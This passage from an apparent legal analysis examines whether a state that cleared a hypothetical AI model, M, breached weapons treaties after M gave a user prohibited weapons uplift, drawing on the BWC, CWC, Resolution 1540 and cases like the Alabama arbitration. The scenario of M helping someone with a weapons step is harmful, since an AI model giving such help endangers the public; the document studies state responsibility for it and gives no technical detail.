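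If notice dates from 12 October, State A is not responsible for that help. To establish that date, State A would have to argue that the September report was too weak to reveal a serious risk and that even a careful institute could not have confirmed the risk sooner. The first argument depends on what the report contained, and the second is hard to make if the institute left the report in a queue.

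Even counting from the October date, State A took eight days to restrict M. On that date it was already certain of the danger and had only to get one company to cut off access. If its duty was to restrict M promptly, it would need a very good reason for taking more than a day or two. If its duty was only to prevent M from helping anyone make weapons, the delay would be a breach only if M helped another user do so during those eight days.

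## What the prohibition says and whose conduct it covers

A court judging State A would begin with the words State A had agreed to. Negotiators drafting a prohibition on AI assistance with weapons would probably borrow from existing texts. The closest are the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private actors. The resolution binds every UN member.

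| Provision | What the state must do | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| BWC Article I | "Never in any circumstances" develop, produce or keep biological weapons | Second |
| BWC Article III | Not transfer them to anyone, and not "assist, encourage, or induce" states or international organisations to get them | Second if read literally, third if assisting requires knowledge |
| BWC Article IV | Take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" their development on its territory or under its control | Mostly first |
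| CWC Article I(1)(d) | Never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention bans | Second if read literally, third if assisting requires knowledge |
| CWC Article VI(2) | Adopt "the necessary measures to ensure" that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes | First |
| CWC Article VII(1) | Prohibit people and companies from doing what the state itself may not do, and "not permit" it in places under its control | Second for passing the law, third for "not permit" |
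| Resolution 1540, paragraph 1 | Not give "any form of support" to private actors seeking these weapons | Same as "assist" |
| Resolution 1540, paragraphs 2 and 3 | Adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" and take "effective measures" against proliferation | First |

### Does a chatbot come under these texts?

None of these provisions mentions software. Article I of the BWC bans agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The CWC defines chemical weapons in a similar way. M is not a germ or a chemical, and the company did not design it to deliver one, so State A could own M without owning a banned weapon. These provisions cover M only if it helps someone get a weapon, or if State A has to control it to stop others from making one.

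Read literally, Article III of the BWC does not cover the advice given to the user in State B, who is a private person. It bans transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes private people, but only transfers of the agents, weapons and equipment themselves. It also bans assisting "in any way", which would cover advice, but only advice to a state, a group of states or an international organisation. A reader of UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* would miss this gap, because it summarises Article III as a ban on assisting "anyone". State B would do better to cite the convention's review conferences, where member states have declared Article III broad enough to cover recipients below the level of the state. Courts take such shared understandings into account, but "recipient" is a word from the ban on transfers, so the declarations may not extend the ban on assistance.

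The CWC bans assisting "anyone", so State B would have a stronger case if M had helped the user with a step in making a nerve agent than with a step in making a biological weapon. Resolution 1540 narrows the difference because it forbids supporting private actors who attempt to develop either kind of weapon. None of the three texts covers cyber weapons.

### "Prohibit and prevent", "ensure" and "effective measures"

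The duty to prohibit in Article IV of the BWC is close to an obligation of result, because a state can prohibit something by passing a law and a court can easily check whether it has done so. State A would therefore be in breach if it had no law against making biological weapons, however good its institute was. The duty to prevent is a duty of effort, as the International Court of Justice held about genocide. This duty supports the first view, and also the third once the state has had a warning.

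State B could reply that Article IV requires "any necessary measures", so if someone makes a weapon, the state must have left out a necessary one. That reading would make every failure to prevent a weapon a breach. It also conflicts with *Pulp Mills*, where the Court treated a duty to adopt suitable measures as an obligation of conduct.

Geography is a bigger obstacle for State B. Article IV covers weapons work on State A's territory or under its jurisdiction or control, and the user was in State B. M's computers may be in State A, but the article lists developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining weapons, not advising. State B would have to argue that development takes place wherever the expertise comes from. That argument is plausible for a team of scientists working by video link, but less so for a chatbot that helped with one step.

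The Seabed Disputes Chamber read the word "ensure" in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a duty to do one's utmost. Article VI(2) of the CWC uses the same word, so its duty is probably less strict than it sounds. The article also concerns toxic chemicals in places under State A's authority, so it barely applies to M.

Article VII(1) is more useful to State B. It requires State A to prohibit companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids State A to do, including assisting with chemical weapons. State A must also "not permit" such activity in places under its control. In ordinary usage, people permit only what they know about, which favours the third view. State B can point out that the institute permitted M's release, but permitting the sale of a product it believed to be harmless is different from permitting help with weapons. State B's argument gets much stronger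 after 12 October, because State A then knew what M could do.

Under Resolution 1540, states must enforce their laws as well as adopt them, though an effective measure can still fail occasionally. The resolution also requires controls over "related materials", which include technology that people could use to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but only if relevant treaties or arrangements already cover that technology or it appears on a national control list. A state that puts advanced AI models on its list may therefore take on a duty under the resolution that a less careful state avoids.

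### Can a state assist without knowing it?

Read literally, a promise never to assist anyone in any way favours the second view, because it does not mention knowledge. State A's belief that M was safe would then be irrelevant. But on that reading a state would also be in breach whenever a terrorist learned some chemistry in a public library. The treaties also list "assist" alongside "encourage" and "induce", which are normally deliberate acts.

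Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility supports a narrower reading. Under it, a state is responsible for assisting another state's wrongful act only if it knows the circumstances of that act. The International Law Commission's commentary also requires that the state intended to facilitate the act, and lawyers disagree about whether a commentary can add intent to an article that mentions only knowledge. Article 16 does not apply directly to M, because the user in State B is not a state. State A would have to argue by analogy that "assist" means the same in a weapons treaty as it does in Article 16.

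Other treaties use different tests. The Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for the laws of war, and Boutin, citing the Red Cross's commentary, writes that a state can breach this duty with only constructive knowledge. The Arms Trade Treaty expressly forbids a state to authorise a transfer if it knows that the weapons would be used for war crimes. A state without that knowledge must still assess the risk. State B could cite the Arms Trade Treaty to argue that negotiators who want a knowledge requirement write one into the treaty, and that the CWC has none.

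Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, in their 1994 commentary on the CWC, count technical know-how as a form of assistance, which would include what M provided. But they mean help to someone who is resolved to carry out a banned activity. Governments have sometimes defined the word more narrowly. When Australia joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, it declared that it understood "assist" to mean actual and direct physical participation, which would exclude any help from a chatbot.

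The better reading is that assisting requires at least knowledge. On that reading, State A did not assist anyone before 12 October, unless a court found that it had actual knowledge earlier. So a ban that sounds absolute may protect State B less than an ordinary duty to prevent, which applies even if State A only should have known. Negotiators can avoid this by writing "knows or should know" into the treaty.

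### An ability, an answer or a weapon

A prohibition also has to specify what must not happen. It could be breached when a model has a dangerous ability, when the model helps someone try to make a weapon, or when it contributes to a finished weapon.

The existing treaties are mainly about weapons and the work that leads to them. They cover development as well as production, and Resolution 1540 also covers attempts, so a state cannot wait to act until someone has made a weapon. But none of these texts prohibits the mere ability to help make weapons. If M had been dangerous for a year and nobody had misused it, State A would not have been responsible for any banned act under them, although it might still have lacked a law that they require.

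A rule about help actually given requires evidence of what the user intended. The BWC bans agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same advice from M may contribute to a weapon in one laboratory and a vaccine in another. If the user in State B was a curious student who never meant to make anything, M helped with a weapons step but did not help anyone "engage in" an activity banned by the CWC. State B would have to establish the user's purpose and obtain the conversation, which the company keeps.

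An ability is easier to investigate, because testers can look for it before anyone gets hurt and without knowing who the users are. But a rule against an ability also covers models that only honest scientists use. The rule must also specify whether safeguards count. The developers of the strongest models no longer claim that their models give no dangerous help without safeguards, so a rule that ignored safeguards might ban most of the leading systems of 2026. A rule that applies to the model as the public can use it, with safeguards on, is closer to what an institute clears.

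To apply to M, the wording must also cover what a model can do in combination with a tool. M gave prohibited uplift only when used with a new tool, so State A could argue that a rule about what "a model" can do does not cover that uplift.

### State models, private models and state direction

State A breaches a duty not to assist only if the assistance counts as its own act. Suppose its defence ministry had built M and put it online. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does counts as an act of the state, and under Article 7 this holds even if officials exceeded their authority or ignored instructions. But attribution depends on human conduct, and M's answers are the output of a machine.

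Boutin deals with this by looking for the person whose decision determined the outcome. If a soldier uses image recognition as a visual aid and can also see the target, the soldier's own conduct counts. If an air defence system fires automatically, the operator has too little time and information to intervene, so the decision to switch the system on counts instead. Nobody checks M's answers before users see them, so M resembles the air defence system. The relevant act would be the ministry's decision to offer M to the public.

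Boutin also considers whether a highly autonomous future system could be an agent of the state under Article 8. This would solve the attribution problem, but it would treat the machine as an independent agent, and she prefers to keep humans at the centre of the law.

Article 8 normally applies to people and companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. If State A had told the company to train a version of M without refusals for the army, the training would count as State A's act. A subsidy or a block of shares would not be enough. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. It declined to treat the rebels' abuses in general as American acts because it had not been proved that the United States controlled the operations in which they were committed. State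 A has much less influence over its company than the United States had over the contras.

In the actual case, the company built M for its own reasons, and its conduct is private. Under Article 11, private conduct is still attributable to a state if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. In the Tehran Hostages case, the Court held that the occupation of the embassy became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided it should continue. A minister who praises M as a national success has not adopted its answers in this sense, nor has an institute that approves it for sale. A government that learned of the danger and insisted on keeping M online to keep the dangerous function available would be much closer to Iran's position.

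The clearance is a separate act by State A, just as a transport ministry's certificate for a bus is an act of the state even when a private driver operates the bus. If the law let companies clear their own models, Article 5 would probably attribute those clearances to State A too, because the companies would be exercising governmental authority, but it would not attribute their sales.

The choice of verb therefore matters a great deal to State B. State A helped the company sell M by clearing it, but that is hard to describe as assisting a weapons-maker whom nobody in its government had heard of. A duty to prevent, to ensure or not to permit fits the facts better, because it concerns what a state does about other people's conduct. Under such a duty, State B doesn't have to attribute M's answers to State A.

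### Boutin's case for responsibility before release

Boutin argues that a state can be in breach before anyone uses an AI system, because obligations to take active steps apply during its design. If state bodies develop or buy the system, their conduct already counts as the state's, so they have to build those obligations into the design and test for compliance.

One of Boutin's examples is Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. She would extend this requirement to some military AI that is not itself a weapon. She also holds that a state must test the systems it buys and ask suppliers for information, and that neither secrecy nor "wilful blindness" excuses a failure to do so. If a system cannot comply, the state has to stop the project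 or redesign it with more human involvement.

This argument would apply with little change if the defence ministry had built M, provided that the prohibition requires active steps. It applies less directly to a private model, for which Boutin relies on a state's duty to regulate companies within its jurisdiction, for instance by having their systems tested and certified. She bases that duty mainly on human rights law and describes the standard as reasonable diligence. State A already has a certification scheme, so a court following her argument would again have to assess the quality of the March tests and the monitoring afterwards.

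Her view of strict liability also helps State A. She thinks states should debate strict liability for military AI because the technology is unpredictable, but says it would require new rules. Her view would therefore be hard to cite for the claim that current law already makes a careful state responsible for a civilian chatbot.

### How proposed agreements word the duty

Diplomats have had few occasions to write a rule for a case like M's. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) explain in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* that negotiators largely left the weaponisation of civilian AI out of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology, because military uses were outside its scope. The talks on autonomous weapons and the international summits on military AI deal only with military systems, so they do not cover a civilian model that helps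 a private person make a weapon.

The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), deals with a different danger. It proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards such systems.

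Under Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state "prohibits and prevents" this development within its borders. The BWC's obligation is to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent". Leaving out the reference to measures appears to turn a duty of effort into a duty of result. Scher and colleagues do this deliberately because they believe a single failure anywhere could be fatal to humanity.

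Scher and colleagues define much of the duty in numbers to make it workable. States may not carry out or permit a training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and runs above 10²² need approval. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but write that "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" this before training. A number also leaves less room for argument than a word like "substantially". They cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

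A cap on training would not settle State A's case, because M could help people make weapons even if the company trained it within the limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) also takes such a cap as his template, and notes that AI would keep improving under it through better data and methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking what people do with an existing one.

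Three techniques from the draft would still be useful in a prohibition on weapons assistance. The first is a list of what counts as assisting with banned research, including funding, hosting, teaching and publishing, which removes much of the room for argument about what "assist" means. The second is a presumption that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent. Negotiators could similarly presume that a state knows of any report its test institute has received. The last is a requirement that a state report and halt any illegal training run it discovers. This resembles the third view, but Article IV sets no deadline and leaves open whether the state was already in breach before the discovery.

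Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis in August, considers a deal on AI and biological weapons unrealistic for now. He argues that the great powers would first have to share a fear, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that they need to act on it. He sees neither Russia nor China as willing to hold serious talks. He would also limit the number of participants because each additional one makes agreement harder, and he warns that China might use negotiations to slow the United States down. He writes that China, in earlier talks on conventional arms, proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

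Some of this is already out of date, since the United States and China agreed to their regular dialogue on AI the following month. But nothing since August shows that either government wants a binding rule. Lewis's warning about thresholds also applies to uplift, because a state could propose a limit that its rival's strongest model exceeds but its own does not.

His account of the danger is less convincing. He says that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change this. He also writes that nobody has used them except in attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. That leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

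Lewis would look at how to supplement existing agreements such as the BWC. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, also looked to that convention, but more hopefully. He urged the member states to use the opening created by Trump's proposal for AI verification rather than dwell on the proposal's details. For M, the most useful supplement would be a modest agreement among the member states that Article III's ban on assistance covers help to private people and help that comes through software.

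### Three clauses and their results for State A

The clauses below are illustrations, and none comes from an existing treaty or proposal. In each, "prohibited uplift" includes uplift that a model gives in combination with other tools available to the public. An absolute ban could read:

> No AI model that gives prohibited uplift shall be available to the public with a Party's clearance, whether or not the Party knew of the uplift.

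This gives the same result as the second view, a breach that lasted until 20 October and included the help on 10 October. The clause avoids the word "ensure" because that word would let State A cite the Seabed Disputes Chamber. It also avoids "assist", so State B does not have to prove knowledge or attribute M's answers to State A.

A duty of care could read:

> Each Party shall take all reasonable measures, before and after release, to prevent AI models it has cleared from giving prohibited uplift.

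This gives the same result as the first view. The clearance on 1 March was lawful if the tests were good enough, and the known facts are not enough to determine whether State A took enough care afterwards. Because the clause uses the verb "prevent", State A could also cite Article 14(3) to argue that no breach began before M first gave someone prohibited uplift.

Negotiators could keep that duty and add a time limit:

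> A Party that receives a credible report of prohibited uplift shall restrict the functions concerned within 72 hours, until it has checked the report. It shall in any case restrict them within 24 hours of confirming the uplift.

If the report of 15 September was credible, State A had until 18 September to restrict M. It would have been in breach from then until 20 October, a period of 32 days during which M helped the user in State B. A court would not have to decide whether 27 days was a reasonable time to confirm the report, because State A could have restricted the dangerous functions first and then taken as long as it needed.

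The states would then dispute whether the September report was "credible". A treaty could define a credible report as one that identifies the model and the tool and describes steps that testers can repeat. If the September report did not meet that definition, only the second deadline would apply. State A would then have been in breach from 13 to 20 October. The user would have got the help three days before that breach began, so State B could not rely on the time limit.

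## Earlier cases in which a clearance proved wrong

The court case closest to State A's is more than 150 years old and concerns warships that left British ports during the American Civil War. In three modern arms-control cases, a state's nuclear, biological or chemical holdings turned out to be larger than it had declared or believed. No tribunal ruled on these, but international bodies had to decide how to respond.

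The warships are a good test of the three views. If Britain had a duty to achieve a result, it should have had to pay for every warship that got out. If its duty was to take care or to act on warnings, the outcome should have depended on what British officials knew about each ship and when.

### Warships from neutral Britain

Britain declared itself neutral on 13 May 1861. The Confederacy, the southern states that had broken away from the United States, had few shipyards, so its agents bought ships in Britain. British law forbade equipping a warship for use against a friendly country. The agents got round this by sending the ships out of port unarmed and arming them elsewhere. The ships then captured and burned American merchant vessels.

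In the Treaty of Washington of 1871, Britain and the United States agreed to submit the American claims to five arbitrators. Each government named one, and Italy, Switzerland and Brazil named the others. The arbitrators had to apply three rules set out in the treaty. First, a neutral government had to use due diligence to stop anyone from equipping a ship that the government had "reasonable ground to believe" would fight a friendly power, and to stop such a ship from leaving. Second, it could not let either side in the war use its ports as a naval base. Third, it had to use due diligence to make everyone under its jurisdiction respect the first two rules.

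The arbitrators gave their decision in Geneva on 14 September 1872, and The London Gazette published it ten days later. They held that a neutral government must use due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that its failure would create for either side in the war. The table shows how they applied this to the three ships that mattered most. The American claims, which include 7 per cent interest, come from a later issue of the Gazette.

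| Ship | When Britain was first at fault | Vote against Britain | American claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Before she left Liverpool in July 1862 | 5 to 0 | $11.3 million |
| Florida | Before she left Liverpool in March 1862 | 4 to 1 | $7.9 million |
| Shenandoah | During her stay at Melbourne in early 1865 | 3 to 2 | $5.8 million |

### The Alabama and the late order

On 23 June 1862, Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London and later one of the five arbitrators, warned the British Foreign Secretary about the future Alabama, then under construction at Liverpool as Number 290. Customs officials investigated and reported on 1 July that they did not have sufficient grounds to detain her. The Americans kept sending evidence, including sworn statements. Some of the papers went to a government lawyer who had fallen seriously ill, and several days passed before his colleagues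 took over. On 29 July they advised seizing the ship, but she had left that morning. Two other vessels, the Agrippina and the Bahama, brought her equipment to her near Terceira in the Azores.

The ship escaped 36 days after the first warning, and State A took 35 days to end access to M. The arbitrators did not say how many days would have been acceptable. They found that Britain had ignored repeated warnings and failed to take "in due time any effective measures of prevention". Its order to detain the ship came too late to be carried out. The arbitrators did not mention the customs finding of 1 July in their decision. Officials may have made that finding honestly, but it evidently did not excuse what happened over the next four weeks.

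Britain also argued that its law gave it too little power to act. The arbitrators rejected this, holding that a government cannot excuse a lack of diligence by pointing to "the insufficiency of the legal means of action which it possessed". Parliament had passed a stronger law in 1870, before the ruling. The ruling would count against State A if the institute spent the eight days after 12 October looking for a legal basis to restrict M.

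Britain's duty continued after the Alabama escaped. The arbitrators criticised Britain for a feeble pursuit and for letting the ship use colonial ports, where officials should have seized it. On this reasoning, a state that had allowed the release of a dangerous open-weight model would still have to act against the copies within its reach.

### The Florida and the colonial court

The case of the Florida comes closest to a formal clearance. She was built at Liverpool as the Oreto, supposedly for the Italian government. The Italian consul said he knew nothing about her, and Adams told the Foreign Secretary on 18 February 1862 that she was for the Confederacy, according to *The Alabama Arbitration*, an early history of the dispute. She sailed anyway, and officials seized her at Nassau in the Bahamas, then a British colony, but a court there released her. She then took on her guns at Green Cay,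 a nearby island, with help from a British ship.

The arbitrators held by four votes to one that the acquittal "cannot relieve Great Britain from the responsibility incurred by her" under international law. The wording better supports a narrow reading, that a later court decision could not undo Britain's earlier carelessness at Liverpool, where it had the American warnings. State B might read it more broadly, to mean that an official clearance never protects a state. The arbitrators also found the colonial authorities negligent, so they did not hold Britain responsible merely because a court had reached the wrong result.

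Even on the narrower reading, the 1 March clearance would not protect State A if the tests behind it were careless. State A's position is better than Britain's in one respect, because State A had no specific warning about M when it cleared the model.

### The Shenandoah and the later fault

The Shenandoah resembles M more than the other two ships do. She left London in 1864 as a merchant ship called the Sea King and became a warship near Madeira. All five arbitrators agreed that Britain had not failed to act diligently up to that point. Like M, she left a state's control when officials had no reason to stop her, and became dangerous because of something added later.

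In January 1865 the Shenandoah arrived in Melbourne, in the British colony of Victoria. By then the authorities knew it was a Confederate warship. Its crew secretly recruited men in the port, and an argument before the arbitrators, printed in The London Gazette, mentions forty who enlisted on the night the ship left. Three of the five arbitrators found the Melbourne authorities negligent. They held Britain responsible for everything the ship did after it sailed on 18 February, but for nothing it had done before it reached Melbourne.

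The arbitrators dated Britain's responsibility from its own carelessness. This is hard to reconcile with a duty of result, under which Britain would have been responsible from the ship's first attack on an American vessel. If a court treated M the same way, State A would not be responsible for an honest and careful clearance, but it would be responsible for what M did after the point when a careful institute would have restricted it.

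The ruling also helps State B. The arbitrators held Britain responsible for "all acts" of the ship after Melbourne and did not ask which captures she could have made without the forty recruits. By analogy, State B might not have to prove that a particular delay at the institute led to the help on 10 October, as long as State A was already at fault by then. But the vote was three to two, and the authorities in Melbourne were dealing with a known warship, while State A had only a report on 15 September.

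### How far the award reaches

The arbitrators did not hold Britain responsible for every British-built ship that attacked American merchants. They unanimously found it not responsible for five other Confederate cruisers, including the British-built Georgia, and reached the same finding on a sixth, the Retribution, by three votes to two. They also excluded claims about five more vessels for lack of evidence.

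The arbitrators treated smaller ships that served the Alabama and the Florida as accessories, and gave them the same decision as the main ship. State B could try this argument if someone had used M's answers to train another dangerous model. The comparison is loose, because the smaller ships worked for the same navy as the main ships, while the second model might belong to a company with no connection to M's maker.

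Britain had to pay 15.5 million dollars in gold, compared with claims of about 25 million for the three main ships. The arbitrators refused to award the cost of hunting the cruisers or the profits owners had hoped to make.

All this supports the first and third views, but less strongly than it seems to. The treaty required the arbitrators to apply due diligence and "reasonable ground to believe", so they did not themselves decide that neutral states had a duty of effort rather than a duty of result. If the treaty had made Britain answerable for any warship that left its ports, the same arbitrators might have made Britain pay for the Georgia too. Britain also refused to accept that the three rules had been law during the war. It agreed only to be judged as if it had promised to follow them, partly to improve relations with the United States. The award is therefore good evidence of how judges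 apply a duty of care to a release that went wrong, but weak evidence that a prohibition on weapons assistance contains such a duty.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

If a country has promised not to make nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that it uses its nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Under an agreement in force since 1975, South Korea had to report such material and what it did with it. Its officials told the agency that the country's laser research did not use nuclear material. They refused the agency's requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. They admitted inspectors in March 2004 but did not let them take environmental samples.

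On 23 August 2004 South Korea corrected its account, telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment increases the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. The scientists made about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10 per cent on average and up to 77 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes other unreported work, including the production of about 154 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s and an experiment in separating plutonium in 1982. The agency had found traces of the plutonium in 1997, but South Korea did not admit to the experiment until March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the finding.

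The government said it discovered the laser experiments only in June 2004. The institute had not told the science ministry about them, according to Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, which concludes that the ministry's ignorance led it to breach the agreement by not reporting them. This is weak support for the second view. The ministry's ignorance did not prevent a breach, but the South Korean institute was a state body and its scientists knew exactly what they had done, so this is not really a case of a state that did not know. It is closer to a case in which State A's testers found the danger in March and hid the result from their minister.

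The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, listed four ways in which South Korea had failed to meet its reporting obligations and called the failures a matter of serious concern. The Board of Governors, which represents the member states, agreed on 26 November. The board also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and it welcomed South Korea's cooperation (IAEA, 2004). Neither ElBaradei's report nor the board's conclusion used the term "non-compliance". Under the agency's statute, the board would have had to report a finding of non-compliance to the UN Security Council.

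South Korea's disclosure was prompt only if one counts from June 2004. It also came when concealment was getting harder, because a protocol giving the agency wider powers had taken effect for South Korea that February. The board said the case showed how useful the protocol was.

Critics thought the board had been too lenient. The Japan Times Weekly's *South Korea* (2004) reported that Seoul "escaped with relatively mild criticism". Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compared South Korea's treatment with Iran's. The agency reported on both countries in the same month and went on investigating Iran, although South Korea had admitted similar violations and had enriched some uranium to a higher level. Iran's hidden programme was much larger, which explains part of the difference. South Korea probably also benefited from being a close ally of the United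 States.

### Smallpox in a storage room

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories were supposed to destroy their remaining virus or send it to one of two repositories, in Russia or at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. In 1999 the WHO's member states agreed that the existing stocks could stay at "the two current locations" for a limited time, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). So officially, the United States held the virus only in Atlanta.

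On 1 July 2014, a scientist clearing out a shared US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cold room near Washington found 12 cardboard boxes holding 327 vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. The dates on the vials' labels ran from 1946 to 1964. An investigation by CDC (2014) and the FBI found live virus in at least two of the six smallpox vials. As far as the staff they interviewed knew, nobody had ever locked the room.

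By about 6 p.m. the vials were in a secure laboratory, and within another hour the FBI and the CDC knew about them. The early handling had flaws. An official carried the vials to another building in a cardboard box and heard them clinking as she walked. FDA (2016) later listed the delay in notifying the right officials as one of its findings, although the delay lasted only about six hours. By comparison, State A's institute took 27 days just to confirm its report, though testing a model for uplift is much harder than reading a label. The CDC destroyed the smallpox vials in February 2015 with WHO officials observing, after a search of government laboratories had found no others.

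The harshest findings concerned the decades before the vials were found. The FDA admitted that it had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, or in 2003 when stricter American rules on dangerous pathogens took effect. An outside panel found "numerous missed opportunities" to discover the vials but called the 2014 response appropriate and thorough, according to its summary (reproduced in University of Toledo, 2017). Tim Murphy, who chaired a congressional hearing on the case, said the agencies could have found the vials "years earlier" with a little more effort, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

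The United States arguably had constructive knowledge of the vials, because a proper inventory would have found them. An international court applying the third view might have held that the country had notice from the 1980s, but no international body made such a finding. The CDC concluded that the storage did not meet American rules. WHO's summary of the relevant meeting records the discovery and the search but does not mention a breach.

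One reason is that the limit of two repositories for smallpox virus rests on resolutions of the WHO's members, which do not bind states as a treaty does. The Biological Weapons Convention does bind the United States. On the strictest reading, a state could breach the convention's ban on keeping biological weapons by forgetting a box of live smallpox virus, but the convention has no inspectorate that could have ruled on whether this was a breach.

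### Libya's second declaration

When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it had to declare its entire chemical weapons stockpile. Muammar Gaddafi's government declared 25 tonnes of mustard agent, 1,400 tonnes of chemicals for making weapons and more than 3,500 unfilled bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, checked the declared stocks and monitored their destruction. Libya had destroyed more than half of the mustard agent by February 2011, when the destruction plant broke down shortly before civil war spread across the country.

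The rebels overthrew Gaddafi that year. On 1 November 2011 the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found what they believed were more chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2011). They filed a formal declaration on 28 November and invited inspectors. OPCW (2012) reported that the inspectors confirmed an undeclared stock of mustard agent and found that a set of artillery shells were also chemical munitions.

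Accounts differ on whether the shells were filled. An OPCW spokesman said they were "not ready to use" because nobody had filled them, according to CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*. But Asharq Al-Awsat's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2014) described the newly found munitions as loaded with mustard gas. Libya resumed destroying its chemical weapons in early 2013 under its new government.

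On a plain reading, Libya had been in breach since 2004 for leaving weapons out of its declaration. A revolution does not end a state's responsibility for what its previous government did. Yet the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2011* (2012) records the new declaration without calling the old one a breach. It also notes that no member state asked for a challenge inspection, which a member can demand if it suspects another of cheating. The OPCW simply told Libya to submit a plan for destroying all its declared stocks by 29 April 2012. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* treats the new government's openness as a reason to be more confident that it meant to comply.

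### Disclosure, clearance and concealment

The modern cases suggest that a state is treated more mildly if it reports its own failure and helps correct it. All three states did this, and no international body imposed a penalty. But disclosure did not cancel the breach, and the IAEA still recorded that South Korea had failed to meet its reporting obligations, even as the board thanked it for cooperating. State A could hope for similar leniency if it told other governments about M, but the timeline does not record that it told anyone.

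Earlier official assurances gave states little protection. Britain could not rely on the ruling of the court at Nassau, and Libya's declaration remained incomplete despite years of inspections. The OPCW's inspectors could count the weapons Libya showed them but could not prove that there were no others, and the institute that tested M had the same difficulty. But no tribunal or treaty body in these cases treated an honest mistake in a clearance as a breach in itself, and the arbitrators held that Britain had committed no breach when the Shenandoah left London.

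Two of the modern cases are less useful to State B because they involved concealment, whereas State A hid nothing. South Korean scientists and Gaddafi's government knew what they were hiding, so both states would have been in breach under any of the three views. The smallpox vials are the only modern example here of an honest mistake, and it is doubtful that the United States had broken a binding rule. The 1872 decision is therefore still the best evidence on how the law treats a state that acted in good faith under a binding prohibition.

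M also differs from the ship and the vials. Officials could have held the Alabama at the quay, and the CDC could destroy every vial found. The company could likewise cut off access to M, but nobody could take back what the user in State B had learned. M's danger is harder to recognize than that of the Alabama, which looked suspicious to customs officials, because someone can read M's answers for weeks without knowing whether they would help a novice.

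Politics also affected the outcomes. Britain accepted the arbitration because it wanted to settle its dispute with the United States. NATO countries had helped Libya's new rulers take power and had little reason to accuse them over weapons that Gaddafi had hidden. The member states on the boards of the IAEA and the OPCW look after their own interests, so a board's decision not to declare a breach is not a legal ruling that there was none. If M came from a country with few allies, other governments might treat the same 35 days much more harshly.

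## What a state must do once it knows

Under all three views, State A must act once it knows M is dangerous. But the weapons treaties do not list the steps a government should take with a model like M, so a lawyer has to work them out from other parts of international law.

### The 2001 articles on preventing harm

The most detailed source is a separate text, the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). It covers lawful activities that might harm another country, such as running a nuclear plant. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk.

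The commentary describes situations much like M's. An activity that was safe at first can become risky, and the articles then start to apply to it. For example, an earthquake can make a sound reservoir dangerous, which resembles a danger that arises later. New scientific knowledge can also reveal a weakness in a structure, which resembles a latent danger. In either case the state has to respond, even if it was right to approve the project.

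The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and a UN page last updated in 2015 lists no treaty based on them (United Nations, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*). The articles bind states only where they reflect customary international law. The core duty to prevent harm is part of that law, but some of the procedural steps may not be.

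A bigger problem with applying the articles to M is that they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission gives the example of stockpiled weapons, which count as hazardous because they might explode, not because someone might fire them in a war. M's answers reach State B as text and do harm only if a user chooses to act on them. State B can therefore use the articles only by analogy.

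### From the first report to restored access

For a hosted model, a sensible response has five steps. For each step, the table gives the closest rule in the 2001 prevention articles and the best authority outside them.

| Step | Closest rule in the prevention articles | Authority outside them |
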